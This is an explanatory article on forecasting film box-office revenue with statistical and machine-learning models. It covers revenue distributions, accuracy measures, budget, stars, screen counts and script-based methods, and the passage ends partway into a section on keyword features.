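# Predicting box-office success before release: the record of machine-learning models, the data that drive their accuracy, and why they fail on new films

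## What is forecast, and what is known at each stage

Box-office forecasting means estimating how much money a film will take in cinemas, usually before it opens. Studios, investors, distributors and cinema owners want these estimates because they commit most of their money before any tickets are sold. A forecaster collects facts about past films, such as their budgets, genres and casts, looks for a pattern linking these facts to revenue, and applies that pattern to an unreleased film. In machine learning, each fact used as an input to the model is called a *feature*.

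Terry, Butler and De'Armond, in *The Determinants of Domestic Box Office Performance in the Motion Picture Industry*, credit Anast with the first study of genre and attendance, in 1967, and Litman with the first multiple regression on film revenue, in 1983. A multiple regression is a formula that adds up the separate effects of several features, and Litman's included the age rating and the presence of a superstar. The significant features were production costs, a science-fiction story, a major distributor, a Christmas release, reviews, and Academy Award nominations and wins. Reviews and awards come after the decision to make a film, so Litman's regression was partly an explanation after the fact. Also in 1983, the screenwriter William Goldman summed up Hollywood's skill at picking hits as "nobody knows anything". The economists De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*,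 took the line as their motto and argued that it is close to literally true.

### Gross, opening weekend and profit

Gross is a film's total ticket sales before cinemas take their share. American studies usually count only the domestic gross, from the United States and Canada. *Predicting movie grosses* (Simonoff and Sparrow, 2000) put the domestic gross at roughly a fifth of a film's total revenue at the end of the 1990s, with the rest coming from foreign cinemas, home video and television.

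The opening weekend is a film's first weekend in cinemas, and it is the most common target of short-range forecasts. Simonoff and Sparrow put it at about a quarter of the domestic gross. De Vany and Walls's figures for 2,015 films from 1984–1996 imply a similar share, since the first week brought in about 35% of the total and weekends about 70% of any week's takings. The opening also affects later revenue, because cinema owners use it to decide whether to keep a film, and later cable and television deals depend on the domestic result. However, it does not always predict how a film will do afterwards. *Godzilla* (1998) opened to very large crowds and then lost its audience because of bad reviews and word of mouth, while *Home Alone* (1990) opened on just over 1,000 screens and was on more than 2,000 in its eighth week.

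Neither figure measures profit. De Vany and Walls estimated that distributors receive about half of the gross, so a film must take roughly twice its production budget to break even in cinemas. The median film in their sample lost $3.8 million (in 1982–84 dollars), and only about the top 22% made their money back from ticket sales. The production budget also leaves out advertising and distribution. Disney's *John Carter* (2012) grossed $282.8 million worldwide on an estimated budget of $263.7 million, but ABC 17 News gives a reported loss of $200 million after marketing, distribution and rights. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* grossed $595 million in 2025, but it cost over $400 million to make, and the film blog World of Reel (2025) estimated the loss at more than $150 million. Even grossing twice the budget may not be enough. *Dumbo* (2019) grossed $353 million on a reported budget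 of $170 million, and Fortune (2019) still counted it as an underperformer because of its huge marketing costs.

Studios spread this risk over a *slate*, the films they release in a year. S&P Global (2026) estimated that Amazon MGM's eight films of 2025 would together lose $5.3 million, although one of them, *A Working Man*, would make a $54.2 million profit.

Investors compare films by return on investment (ROI), which *Early Predictions of Movie Success* (Lash and Zhao, 2015) defines as (revenue − budget) / budget. *Evan Almighty* grossed $100 million on a budget of $175 million, an ROI of about −43%, while *Super Troopers* grossed $18.5 million on $3 million, an ROI of more than 500%. Across the paper's 2,506 films from 2000–2010, the correlation between gross and ROI was only 0.077, which means almost no linear relation. Investors therefore can't pick films by gross alone, but those who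 know the budget can turn a forecast of gross into a forecast of ROI.

ROI can overstate profit, and papers define it differently. Lash and Zhao count the whole gross as revenue, including the half that cinemas keep. Only 36% of their films grossed more than they cost to make. One of their thresholds for success is an ROI of 24%, but by De Vany and Walls's rule a film needs an ROI of 100% to break even in cinemas. *A simple view of the heavy-tailed sales distributions* (2014) defines ROI as gross divided by budget, so a film with an ROI of 0.24 by Lash and Zhao's definition has an ROI of 1.24 by this one.

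Most researchers still forecast gross, because they cannot get cost data. Simonoff and Sparrow had no budget for almost 60% of their 311 films from 1998, and they considered the remaining budgets questionable. *Saving Private Ryan*, for instance, had a deceptively low budget of $65 million because its star and director gave up their normal salaries for a share of the gross. *A simple view of the heavy-tailed sales distributions* had budgets for 108 of 665 films released in 2012.

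### Unequal revenues, and why models use logarithms or bands

A few hits earn most of the money. In De Vany and Walls's sample, the mean gross was $17.0 million and the median $6.9 million, and about 71% of films earned less than the mean. Profits are even more concentrated. *Prediction of a movie's box office using pre-release data* (Bondarenko, 2020) reports, citing a later book by De Vany, that 6.3% of Hollywood's films made 80% of its profit between 1995 and 2005.

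To describe the top of the range, De Vany and Walls fitted a Pareto distribution, a curve on which the chance of exceeding a given revenue falls as a fixed power of that revenue. For films that grossed at least $40 million they estimated the power at 1.91, so that, with x in millions of dollars:

P(gross > x) = (x / 40)^−1.91

Of the films that reach $40 million, about 27% pass $80 million and about 7% pass $160 million. When the power is below 2, the variance, the standard measure of spread, is infinite, so the spread in a sample never settles as more films are added, because a larger hit eventually turns up. From this they concluded that "revenue forecasts have zero precision".

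Other studies describe the top of the range differently. *Blockbusters, Bombs and Sleepers* reports a power of about 2, on the border between finite and infinite variance. Pan and Sinha (2010), in *The statistical laws of popularity*, studied 5,222 films released in the United States from 1999 to 2008 and found a log-normal tail, in which the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve and the variance is finite. They also found two peaks in the distribution, one for films that did very well and one for films that did very poorly, which they connect with distributors opening films in either a great many cinemas or only a few. The disagreement matters less to a forecaster who measures error in multiples, because the logarithm of revenue has finite variance even with a Pareto tail, whereas the variance of errors in dollars may be infinite.

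That is one reason models seldom predict dollars directly. Another is that a few blockbusters dominate a fit in dollars, and a linear model can give impossible forecasts for small films. *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success* (Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész, 2013) fitted a linear model to Wikipedia activity, and the model forecast negative revenue for some very unpopular films. Models can instead predict the logarithm of revenue. The base-10 logarithm of $1 million is 6, of $10 million 7 and of $100 million 8, so equal steps on the scale are equal multiples of revenue.

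Predicting the logarithm of revenue also changes what an effect means. Terry and colleagues modeled 505 films from 2001–2003 using both dollar revenue and its logarithm. In their dollar model, being a sequel adds $18.3 million to any film's revenue. In their logarithmic model, it multiplies revenue by about 1.37, which adds far more dollars for a blockbuster than for an art-house release.

Some researchers instead cut revenue into bands and predict the band, as Sharda and Delen did with nine bands running from "flop" to "blockbuster".

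### Training, testing and measures of accuracy

A model can be accurate on the films it was fitted to and still do badly on others, so researchers hold some films back. They fit the model on a training set and measure its accuracy on a test set. To choose among several versions, they compare them on a third group, the validation set, so that the test films play no part in the choice. *Predicting Gross Movie Revenue* (2018) uses 20% of its films for validation and 20% for testing.

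Film datasets are often too small for researchers to set aside that many films for testing. In 10-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the films into ten groups, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. Mestyán and colleagues used this method on 312 films, and Lash and Zhao used it on 2,506.

Studies usually assign films to the training and test sets at random. This random split lets a model train on films from 2010 and then "forecast" one from 2003. A time-ordered split, in which the model trains on earlier films and is tested on later ones, comes closer to a forecaster's real position. A related danger is leakage, the use of information that was not available on the forecast date. Bondarenko gives the example of an actor's average box office, which must count only films released before the one being forecast, and notes that most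 studies do not report whether they excluded later information.

R² compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who forecasts the average for every film:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. An R² of 0.45 means the model accounts for 45% of the variation in revenue, or in its logarithm if that is the target, not that 45% of the forecasts were right.

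Mean absolute percentage error expresses each miss as a percentage of what the film earned and averages the results. A $50 million forecast has an error of 50% if the film earns $100 million and 100% if it earns $25 million, though it is off by a factor of two in both cases.

For revenue bands, exact-class accuracy ("bingo" in the literature) is the share of films that the model puts in the right band. Within-one-class accuracy ("1-away") also counts films that it puts in a neighbouring band. Mestyán and colleagues quote Sharda and Delen's results as 36.9% exact and 75.2% within one class. Random guessing among nine bands would score 11% and at most a third, respectively.

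Log error is the typical size of a forecast's error on the base-10 logarithm of revenue. A log error of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of about two in revenue. If a model with that log error forecasts $50 million for a film and its errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of films with this forecast will earn between $25 million and $100 million, and 95% will earn between about $12.5 million and $200 million. A film with this forecast and a $40 million budget, which needs about $80 million in cinemas to break even, would have roughly one chance in four of doing so.

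### The timeline of information

Pre-release information is anything a forecaster could know before a film's first public showing in a market. It accumulates over several years, and different people need forecasts at different stages.

The earliest forecast helps a studio decide whether to *greenlight* a film, meaning to pay for making it. At that point the studio has a script or a synopsis, a genre, a rough idea of the season of release, and perhaps a novel or an earlier film that the new one builds on. Lash and Zhao designed their system for this stage. They left out the number of cinemas and the comments under the trailer because neither exists yet, and they regard forecasts made around the release as too late for investors. Banks and outside backers also have to decide with this early information.

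Casting and the budget come next, in no fixed order, because a backer may want a known actor before paying and the actor may want to see the money first. A forecaster can now add the past earnings of the director and cast, and the producer can ask whether a star is worth the fee. *Predicting Gross Movie Revenue* reports an R² of 0.468 on the test films for its best model at this stage, which used features such as the budget, genre, rating, running time and sequel status. That result slightly overstates what a forecaster could achieve at this point, because the rating and running time are only plans until the film is finished. Terry and colleagues note that companies often reshoot or re-edit scenes to get the rating they want.

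Once the film is shot, the studio has to decide how much to spend on advertising it. Simonoff and Sparrow put typical advertising budgets for a large release at $20–30 million in the late 1990s. The trailer comes out, and most of the *consumer data* arrives with it: searches, page views, posts, comments and trailer views. These measure *buzz*, the amount of public attention a film draws before release. Mestyán and colleagues found that the correlation between Wikipedia activity and opening-weekend revenue rose gradually as the release approached. About a month before release, their best model had an R² of 0.77, and the inputs they tried included the number of cinemas. The production money has been spent by this stage, but a forecast can still lead the studio to change the advertising, and sometimes the release date.

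In the last week before release, the number of screens is firm and advance ticket sales are coming in. The forecast now matters mainly to cinema owners, who have to divide their screens among films, and to distributors that still have some advertising money to spend.

Simonoff and Sparrow show that predicting a film's box office becomes much easier with time. Their pre-release model for the films of 1998 used genre, rating, two counts of star actors and whether the film came out in summer. For *Dancing at Lughnasa*, a PG-rated drama with one actor from a magazine's list of the best, they started with a constant of 0.394, subtracted 0.408 for a drama, added 0.380 for the PG rating, subtracted 0.150 for a release outside the summer and added 0.400 for the actor. The sum is 0.616, and 10^0.616 gives a forecast of $4.13 million. The model had an R² of 0.446 and an error of 0.98 on the base-10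 log scale, so the 95% range around that forecast is roughly $45,000 to $380 million.

Adding opening-weekend data cut the log error to 0.17 and raised R² to 0.966 for films that opened on more than ten screens. Star actors and ratings then added nothing. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out 116 very small releases, for which the log error was still 0.54. These figures also measure how well the formulas fit the 1998 films used to build them. For 24 wide releases from the first two months of 1999, the final version's predicted ranges comfortably included the actual gross in 21 cases.

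By then the producer's money is spent, and the decisions that remain are smaller. After *Drop Dead Gorgeous* opened badly in 1999, its distributor, New Line, found that the film was popular with one urban audience, cancelled the national advertising and put the money into regional campaigns, which kept the film in cinemas longer. A film's gross in one country can also be used to forecast its gross in another. Simonoff and Sparrow used the American gross to predict the British one for 67 films that had grossed over $25 million in the United States. Their predictions had an R² of 0.506 and a log error of 0.405, a typical miss by a factor of about two and a half.

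## Budget, cast, sequels, release date and screens

Before a trailer exists, a forecaster has only the facts of the production and its release plan, and must express each as a number to use it in a model. The table gives the usual numeric forms and when a forecaster can know each fact.

| Feature | Usual form | When known |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Dollars adjusted for inflation, often as a logarithm | Estimated at greenlighting; can rise during shooting |
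| Sequel or franchise | 1 for yes, 0 for no | From the start |
| Genre | 1 or 0 for each genre, or the recent record of the genre | From the start |
| Age rating | 1 or 0 for each rating | Planned early; official once the film is finished |
| Cast and director | Past grosses or profits, awards, or a place on a list of stars | During casting |
| Producer and distributor | 1 or 0 for a major company, or the company's past grosses | Producer from the start; distributor sometimes only after shooting |
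| Release date | Month, season or holiday | Planned early; can change until shortly before release |
| Competition | Strength of the films opening around the same time | Roughly, once rivals announce their dates |
| Opening screens | A count | In the last weeks before release |

In *Presenting a Larger Up-to-Date Movie Dataset*, Sen Sharma, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested how well facts known at the planning stage predict a film's worldwide gross. They described each film with 180 numbers and sorted 4,170 films into ten bands by gross, from under $1 million to $350 million or more, with the same number of films in each. Their best model, an ensemble, put 28.7% of the test films in the right band and 59.7% in the right band or an adjacent one. Random guessing would score 10% and 28%.

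### Budget and sequels

Budget is usually one of the strongest early features. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between budget and worldwide gross, where 1 would mean that films rank in the same order on both. In *Predicting Gross Movie Revenue*, Sharmistha Dey modeled the domestic gross of 769 English-language films from 2010–2015 and estimated that it is proportional to the budget raised to the power of 0.551. Doubling the budget multiplies the forecast by about 1.47 if genre, rating, running time and sequel status stay the same. Because forecast gross grows more slowly than budget, a larger budget lowers the forecast return on investment.

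Studios spend more on films that they already expect to do well, so budget predicts ticket sales partly because it reflects the studio's own opinion of the project. The link between the two therefore doesn't show that spending an extra dollar will increase sales.

Dey's model multiplies the forecast for a sequel by about 1.45, close to the 1.37 that Terry and colleagues found for films from 2001–2003. In the sample of De Vany and Walls, the median sequel grossed 1.59 times its budget, compared with 0.72 times for the median film of any kind. But studios mostly make sequels to films that did well, so the sequel feature reflects how audiences received the earlier film. It is a crude measure, because it gives the sequel to a huge hit the same advantage as the sequel to a modest one.

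### Genre, age rating and release date

A genre with higher grosses can have lower returns. De Vany and Walls put the median gross of science-fiction films at $12.0 million and that of horror films at $6.7 million (in 1982–84 dollars). But the median science-fiction film grossed 0.58 times its budget, while the median horror film grossed 1.05 times its budget.

Genres also overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Dey used factor analysis, which groups labels that tend to occur together, to reduce 20 genre labels to eight combined scores. Family, animation, adventure, fantasy and musical fell largely into one score. R² on the validation films rose from 0.445 to 0.504. The grouping may not explain the whole increase, because Dey also dropped the year and month of release from the second model.

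Age rating overlaps with genre. PG films in De Vany and Walls's sample had a median gross of $11.2 million, compared with $5.2 million for R-rated films, which children can see only with an adult. Once Dey's model included budget, running time and genre, the differences between ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

Release dates show a similar pattern. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that films released from May to July and in November and December earn the most on average, which they attribute to school holidays. Studios release roughly the same number of films every month but save their expensive ones for these busy periods. In Dey's first model, which included budget, release month had no significant effect.

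Competition is harder to measure because rivals can also move their release dates. Lash and Zhao measured it by the average star power of all other films due within a month of the planned release. The wide window allows for dates that are still uncertain when the producer needs the forecast.

### How to measure a star

Researchers have measured star power in at least four ways. De Vany and Walls counted a film as having a star if an actor, director, writer or producer appeared on one of two industry lists of powerful people. Others add up the grosses of an actor's earlier films, or count awards and nominations. More recent studies count Facebook likes or Twitter followers.

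These measures pick out different people and predict different things. *Leading by the nodes* (Dadlani, Vo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on networks in the film industry, describes a study of Italian films from 1990–1998 in which past box-office success was associated with commercial success, and good reviews of past films with artistic merit. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite another study, which found that star power predicted revenue when measured by past grosses but not when measured by Academy Awards.

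An actor's past gross also reflects everything else that made the earlier films successful. When Lash and Zhao ranked actors by the total gross of their films, Clark Gregg, a supporting actor in Marvel's superhero films, came first. When they ranked actors by total profit, Orlando Bloom and Elijah Wood, who both appeared in *The Lord of the Rings*, took the top two places. Only Julie Andrews was in the top ten of both lists.

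Facebook likes cause a different problem. To test a model on a film from five years ago, a forecaster needs the number of likes from that time, and Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody has these figures. Today's number may be high because the film was a hit. Some major stars, such as Jennifer Lawrence and Scarlett Johansson, had no verified page.

Sen Sharma and colleagues gave each of the ten top-billed actors six numbers: how many films the actor had made before, those films' total and average gross, the total and average number of people who rated them on IMDb, and the films' average rating. They did the same for directors, writers and production companies. Films from companies with a long record or a billion-dollar hit grossed $191 million more on average than other films, while the gap for star actors was $89 million. This doesn't mean that the company matters more than the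 cast, because the researchers set the threshold for each group by trial and error, and large companies also make the most expensive films.

The casting director, who finds and recommends the actors, is known before they sign. Dadlani and colleagues report a study by Karpov and Marakulin in which the casting director was a better predictor of a film's success than the actors were. Adding data on the working relationships among actors, directors, agents and casting directors raised accuracy by up to 6%.

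### Why studies disagree about stars

Many studies find that stars raise revenue, and others find no effect. *Empirical Generalizations on the Impact of Stars* pooled 172 estimates from 61 studies in search of a general answer. The studies disagree partly because researchers measure stars differently and partly because they predict different outcomes. Lash and Zhao found a correlation of 0.46 between the past gross of a film's actors and its revenue, but only 0.16 with its profit. Stars are expensive, so a film can sell more tickets because of its cast and still earn no more for its investors.

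The hardest problem in measuring a star's effect on gross is selection. In the sample of De Vany and Walls, the median gross was $32.5 million for films with a star and $4.9 million for films without one. But the films with stars also had a higher median budget, at $22.8 million against $9.7 million, and De Vany and Walls thought their scripts might have been better too. They argue that people who become stars are then offered better projects and bigger budgets. The star may simply have been lucky enough to give a good performance in a very good film.

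Hiring patterns support this argument. According to Dadlani and colleagues, Faulkner and Anderson studied 2,430 films from 1965–1980 and found that producers tended to hire directors with a record of high earnings, and that those directors tended to hire actors and cinematographers with similar records. A famous cast is therefore a sign that experienced people had already chosen the project.

With budget, genre, rating, sequel status and year held constant, films with a star were still 13 percentage points more likely to gross $50 million. But when De Vany and Walls tested the stars individually, only 19 had a statistically significant association with hits. They concluded that "the real star is the movie". They also cite Ravid's 1999 study, which concluded that stars play no role in a film's financial success.

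In a 2007 study, Anita Elberse of Harvard used the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game in which players trade shares in unreleased films with play money. The price of a share is the players' forecast of the film's gross in its first four weeks. Elberse looked at how prices moved after more than 1,200 casting announcements. The script and the studio are the same just before and after an announcement, so the change in price comes closer to the value of the star alone.

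On average, a star was worth about $3 million in revenue, far less than the raw revenue gap between films with and without stars. The Harvard Crimson reported Elberse's view that stars' higher salaries offset this gain. Her study also found no sign that signing a star raised the film company's value on the real stock market. The method measures only what players believe about stars, and if they have already heard casting rumours, the price will have moved before the announcement.

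If good projects attract famous actors, a famous cast predicts revenue whether or not the actors bring in any extra viewers. That is enough for a forecast, but a producer deciding whether to pay for a star needs to know how much revenue the star would add, which a forecasting model doesn't estimate.

### Lash and Zhao: forecasting profit before production

Lash and Zhao tried to forecast whether a film would be profitable from who is in it, what it is about, and when it will come out. They drew their 2,506 films from a collection of 14,097, leaving out documentaries, as well as sequels, remakes and other franchise films, whose success depends heavily on the earlier films.

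The "who" features covered the past grosses and profits of the actors and director, and a network of actors who had worked together. The "what" features were the genre, the age rating and 30 topics that software had extracted from plot summaries. The "when" features were the season and the industry's average profit in the previous year. Other features combined these types, such as the cast's experience in the film's genre and the profitability of similar films the year before.

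By their first criterion, a film succeeds if its ROI is at least 24%, as it was for the top 30% of films. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 83.4% of films correctly. That is about 13 percentage points better than calling every film a failure, which would be right 70% of the time. In their 2015 preprint, 82% of the films that the model predicted would succeed did so, but it found only 57.5% of the successful films. Models limited to the features of two earlier studies classified 70.2% and 72.4% of films correctly, hardly better than calling every film a failure.

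Their second criterion was a profit of at least $7.3 million, which 21.4% of films reached. Accuracy rose to 90.4%, but calling every film a failure would now be 78.6% accurate, so the gain over that baseline was slightly smaller than with the first criterion. The preprint gives the same results for a different criterion, an ROI of at least 67%, so the label is probably wrong in one of the two versions. When Lash and Zhao divided films into failures, average films and successes, they classified 67.9% correctly with three equal groups and 73% when the middle group held half of the films.

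A lasso, a regression that sets the coefficients of weak features to zero, kept 48 of 120 features. The strongest by far was the average profit of earlier films that the director and the cast had made together, with a coefficient of 0.143. The next largest positive coefficients were for the director's average past gross (0.039), a winter release (0.036), the actors' total past profit (0.035), and the share of films in the same genre that made a profit the year before (0.033). An R rating had the most negative coefficient, −0.058. Casts that connected groups of actors who had not worked together also did somewhat better.

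Lash and Zhao then used the model to recommend actors. In two films that had lost money, *Abandon* (2002) and *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* (2001), they replaced the three leading actors with others of the same gender and with similar past grosses and career lengths. With the best replacements, the estimated chance of an ROI of at least 24% rose from 0.07 to 0.35 for *Abandon* and from 0.08 to 0.47 for *Captain Corelli's Mandolin*. This treats an association as a cause, because a model trained on which casts appear in profitable films can't determine whether those actors would have made a weak project profitable.

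### Genre popularity over time

Lash and Zhao measured a genre's popularity by its results in the previous year. Shahid and Islam (2023), in *Investigation of time series-based genre popularity features for box office success prediction*, tried to forecast it for the month of a film's release. For each month from 1972 to 2018, they calculated every genre's share of films released, budgets, revenue, ROI and successful films. They extended these series with SARIMAX, a statistical model that projects a series forward from its recent values and yearly cycle, and used the forecasts as features.

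They tested the method on 5,019 English-language films in three classes. A hit had an ROI above about 256%, a flop roughly broke even or lost money, and everything else was average. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, classified 92.4% of films correctly. The same algorithm reached 80.4% with Lash and Zhao's features, and 84.1% and 56.7% with those of two other studies. Always choosing the average class would score 40%. Shahid and Islam also trained on earlier films and tested on later ones.

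This result still shouldn't be credited to genre popularity, because the five genre series together account for only about 9% of the model's total feature importance, while the profit of films that the cast and director made together accounts for 37%. Shahid and Islam don't say that they counted only earlier films in that profit feature. If they didn't, the feature leaks information about the outcome, and it reveals nearly the whole answer for a director and actor who worked together only once. They also describe fitting SARIMAX on data up to 2018 and then using it to forecast the years from 2010, so the forecasts would have drawn on data from the months being predicted.

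Shahid and Islam also changed the films' release dates. On average, about 63% of films moved to a different class, and when every film opened in its genre's most popular month, half of the flops were reclassified as hits. The date changes were hypothetical, so the experiment measures how strongly the date affects the method's classifications. It doesn't show what a film would earn by opening later, and the researchers say they can't recommend release dates from it.

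### Opening screens and the later stages

Dey found a gain from opening data similar to Simonoff and Sparrow's. R² on the test films rose from 0.468 for the pre-production model to 0.771 for a second model that added the opening week's revenue and the IMDb rating. When both are fitted to all 769 films, the first has a log error of 0.43 and the second 0.28. For a film with a forecast of $50 million, the range that should contain about two thirds of outcomes shrinks from $19–134 million to about $26–94 million. The coefficient on the budget falls from 0.551 to 0.179, since the opening week reflects most of what the budget could predict. Forecasting was easier for both models than it would be in practice, because Dey left out films that grossed less than $1 million and removed two of the largest hits, *The Avengers* and *Jurassic World*. The second model also uses IMDb ratings that include votes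 from long after the first week.

The number of opening screens lies between these two stages and is the strongest feature available without data on the public. In Dey's data, it correlates at 0.90 with opening-week revenue and 0.73 with total gross, while budget correlates at 0.64 with gross.

Part of the reason is that people can't buy tickets for a film that isn't showing near them. Netflix made *The Irishman* (2019) mainly for streaming and gave it a short, limited run in cinemas, so its gross is a poor measure of how many people wanted to see it. Sen Sharma and colleagues nonetheless present it as a commercial failure, because it cost $159 million and took only $8 million in cinemas.

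The other reason is that the screen count is already a forecast. Cinemas give their limited screens to the films they expect to fill them, and distributors pay for a wide release only if they expect large crowds. Both have seen the trailer and often the film, know the advertising budget, and follow the competition. The screen count reflects their judgment, so a model can use it without the information behind it. De Vany and Walls similarly say that a model of first-week screens mostly describes the people who book films for cinemas.

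That forecast is sometimes wrong, as screen counts in later weeks show. De Vany and Walls found that sequels opened on nearly twice as many screens as the average film, but by the tenth week their advantage was no longer statistically significant. An extra million dollars of budget was associated with about 34 more screens in the first week and only seven more in the tenth. A star, by contrast, added about 130 screens at the opening and 359 in the fifth week. Cinema bookers seem to have overrated sequels and big budgets and underrated films with stars.

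The screen count reflects other people's forecasts, so it is of little use to investors and cinema owners, who have to make their own. Investors must commit their money long before the count is known, and a cinema owner who uses it to choose films is mostly following other cinema owners. It is most useful to people who neither finance films nor book screens, such as an outside analyst in the week before release.

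## Scripts, posters, trailers and language models

Budget, cast and release date don't describe the story, which is often all a studio has when a project first reaches it. Writers register more than 15,000 screenplays a year with the Writers Guild of America, while the United States produces about 700 films. Studios usually have three or four readers summarise each script and recommend whether to make it. *From Story Line to Box Office* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2007) reports that these readers often disagree, as do the executives above them, and presents a statistical model to give studios a second opinion.

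### Turning a plot into numbers

Eliashberg and colleagues studied 281 films released from 2001 to 2004 but found electronic scripts for only 52. They instead used "spoilers", detailed plot summaries that viewers had posted online after seeing the films. They used a word processor's grammar checker to count each summary's words, sentences and passive sentences.

The researchers then counted how often each word appeared, ignoring word order, and gave each word an importance score:

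importance = (1 − d/D) × N

Here d is the number of summaries that contain the word, D is the total number of summaries, and N is the number of times the word appears in total. If there are 200 summaries, a word that appears 500 times across 100 of them scores 250. The word "the" scores zero because every summary contains it. Eliashberg and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring words and condensed them into two numbers per film, one for words about conversation, such as "say" and "ask", and one for words that suggest violent scenes, such as "shoot" and "die".

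Word counts can't distinguish "Superman kills the villain" from "the villain kills Superman", so three people with training in film read every summary and answered 22 yes-or-no questions taken from screenwriting manuals. They judged, for example, whether the hero has a clear goal, whether the plot avoids coincidences and whether the ending is a surprise. A film's score on each question was the number of readers who answered yes.

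The forecasts came from regression trees, which repeatedly split films into groups by their features and use the average result of a film's final group as its forecast. One tree separated action films from the rest, then split the action films by whether the characters behaved logically. Changing a few training films can produce a very different tree, so the researchers fitted 1,000 trees to random resamples of the training films and averaged their forecasts.

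Eliashberg and colleagues predicted return on investment (ROI). Unlike Lash and Zhao, they counted only the studio's share of the domestic gross as revenue, which they put at 55%. By this measure, the median film lost 27.2% of its budget.

They trained the model on 200 films, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 81. R² was 0.481 on the training films. On the test films, the squared error was 0.752, compared with 0.830 from forecasting the training average for every film, which corresponds to an R² of only about 0.09. The model correctly placed 50 of the 81 films (61.7%) above or below the median return, while guessing would get about half right. It predicted an above-median return for only 22 films. Sixteen of those did beat the median, but the model missed 25 others that also did.

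The readers' answers added very little. With only the word scores and the grammar checker's counts, the model placed 49 films correctly, one fewer than with all the features.

### The 30-film portfolio

To estimate the forecasts' value to a studio, Eliashberg and colleagues ranked the test films by predicted return and took the top 30. These films cost $1,044.5 million and brought the studio $1,098.2 million, a return of 5.1%. Random sets of 30 lost 18.6% on average, and random sets with the industry's usual mix of age ratings (18 R-rated films and 12 others) lost 24.4%.

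This is a large gap, but it comes from one set of 81 films, and a few hits can change the result. One film that grosses $150 million brings the studio $82.5 million, which is about 8 percentage points of return on a portfolio of this size. Studios had already chosen to make all 81 films, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would pick from the thousands of scripts they reject.

The summaries are another weakness, because their writers had seen the finished films. The three features that appeared most often in the trees were the share of passive sentences, the violent-scene score and the number of sentences. Two of these describe how a fan wrote the summary, and a longer summary may just mean the fan liked the film. Eliashberg and colleagues acknowledged that viewers might write differently about good and bad films, but they thought the summaries' matter-of-fact style made this less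 likely. They also found that the summaries' features correlated with the scripts' features for films that had both.

### What a script adds to the budget

Studios usually estimate a budget from the script before they greenlight a film, so the more useful test is how much the script improves a prediction based on that budget. Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang ran this test in *Green-lighting Movie Scripts* (2010), using the shooting scripts of 200 films from 1995–2006.

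Full scripts provide features that plot summaries lack, such as the number of scenes, the share of scenes set indoors and the average length of a speech. Another feature is the sum of the squares of each character's share of the dialogue, which is higher when a few characters dominate. Two characters who speak equally give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten give 0.1. The average film scored 0.16.

Three readers again answered questions about each story, and this time the researchers published how much the readers agreed. Fleiss's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The readers largely agreed on whether a story has a strong villain (0.79) and whether it is a horror story (0.74). They hardly agreed on whether the hero changes (0.10), and they did no better than chance on whether the premise matters to audiences (0.01), which is close to what a studio most wants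 to know.

The forecasting formula combined the budget with the script features:

log(gross) = α + β × log(budget) + f(script) + error

The function f is a sum of many small decision trees. The estimate of β, the exponent on the budget, was 0.908, so doubling the budget multiplies the forecast by almost 1.9. In 10-fold cross-validation, adding the script features to the budget lowered the squared error in log revenue by 7.5%, from 0.941 to 0.870. The typical forecast was then off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.6 for the budget alone. The researchers' own 2007 method had an error of 0.946 on the same films, slightly worse than the budget alone.

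Unlike the earlier model, this one gives a range for each forecast. An independent production company supplied two unproduced scripts, one with a planned budget of $15 million and the other of $50 million. For the cheaper film, the median forecast was $11.9 million and the 90% range was $0.6 million to $39.1 million. For the more expensive one, the median was $54.3 million and the range was $2.8 million to $182.9 million. The average forecasts were higher, at $19.4 million and $87.2 million, but 55% of either is less than the film's budget, so the average forecasts implied that both films would lose money in American cinemas. Eliashberg and colleagues used the ranges to advise the company on how to split an assumed $10 million between the two films, and recommended putting at least $5.5 million into the more expensive one.

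In *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts* (2014), the three researchers changed the method again. They used the script features to calculate a distance between any two scripts, so that scripts with similar genres, vocabulary and story answers are close together. They then applied a kernel method, which bases a forecast on known cases and gives the closest ones the most weight. Its squared error was 29% lower than that of the benchmark methods. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the benchmark. In the 2010 paper, the new model's error was 7.5% below that of a regression on budget alone, but 19% below that of a regression that used all the features and had fitted chance patterns in the training films.

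Later researchers tried to do without the human readers. *From intuition to intelligence* (2021) applies latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each group as a topic. The researchers used each script's topic probabilities as input to several classification algorithms. This avoids the cost of readers and the disagreements between them, but the method ignores word order, so its output still doesn't show which character kills which.

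### Commercial script software

Academic script models have had a mixed reception in the industry. Eliashberg, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, said that many people in Hollywood think his team has "lost it", according to The Penn Gazette's *Compute Me the Money*.

Companies sell similar forecasts, with much less published evidence. At Epagogix, a British company founded in 2003, an employee scores a script on hundreds of categories, such as love scenes and car chases, and an algorithm estimates the gross. Its reported margin of error is about 10%. In one reported test, it forecast that *Lucky You* (2007), a film with a $50 million budget, would take $7 million. The film took $6 million, so the forecast was about 17% too high but correctly predicted a failure. One film can't establish a margin of error, and 10% would be far better than anything in the published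 research, where forecasts from script and budget together are typically off by a factor of 2.5.

Vault AI, an Israeli company, says its software analyses 300,000 to 400,000 elements of a script. It published forecasts for more than 20 films in early 2015, and press reports credited it with many correct predictions that year. Publishing forecasts in advance is a fairer test than describing one success afterwards, because the company can't leave out its failures. But the number of "correct" forecasts means little without a definition of correct and a comparison with a simple forecast based on the budget.

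### Learning from keywords and posters

*Copycat vs. Original* (Chao, Kim and Li, 2025) covers 35,794 films from 1920–2022, too many for readers to score. It describes each film's content using the keywords that users of The Movie Database, a public website, attached to it, such as "high school" or "based on novel or book".

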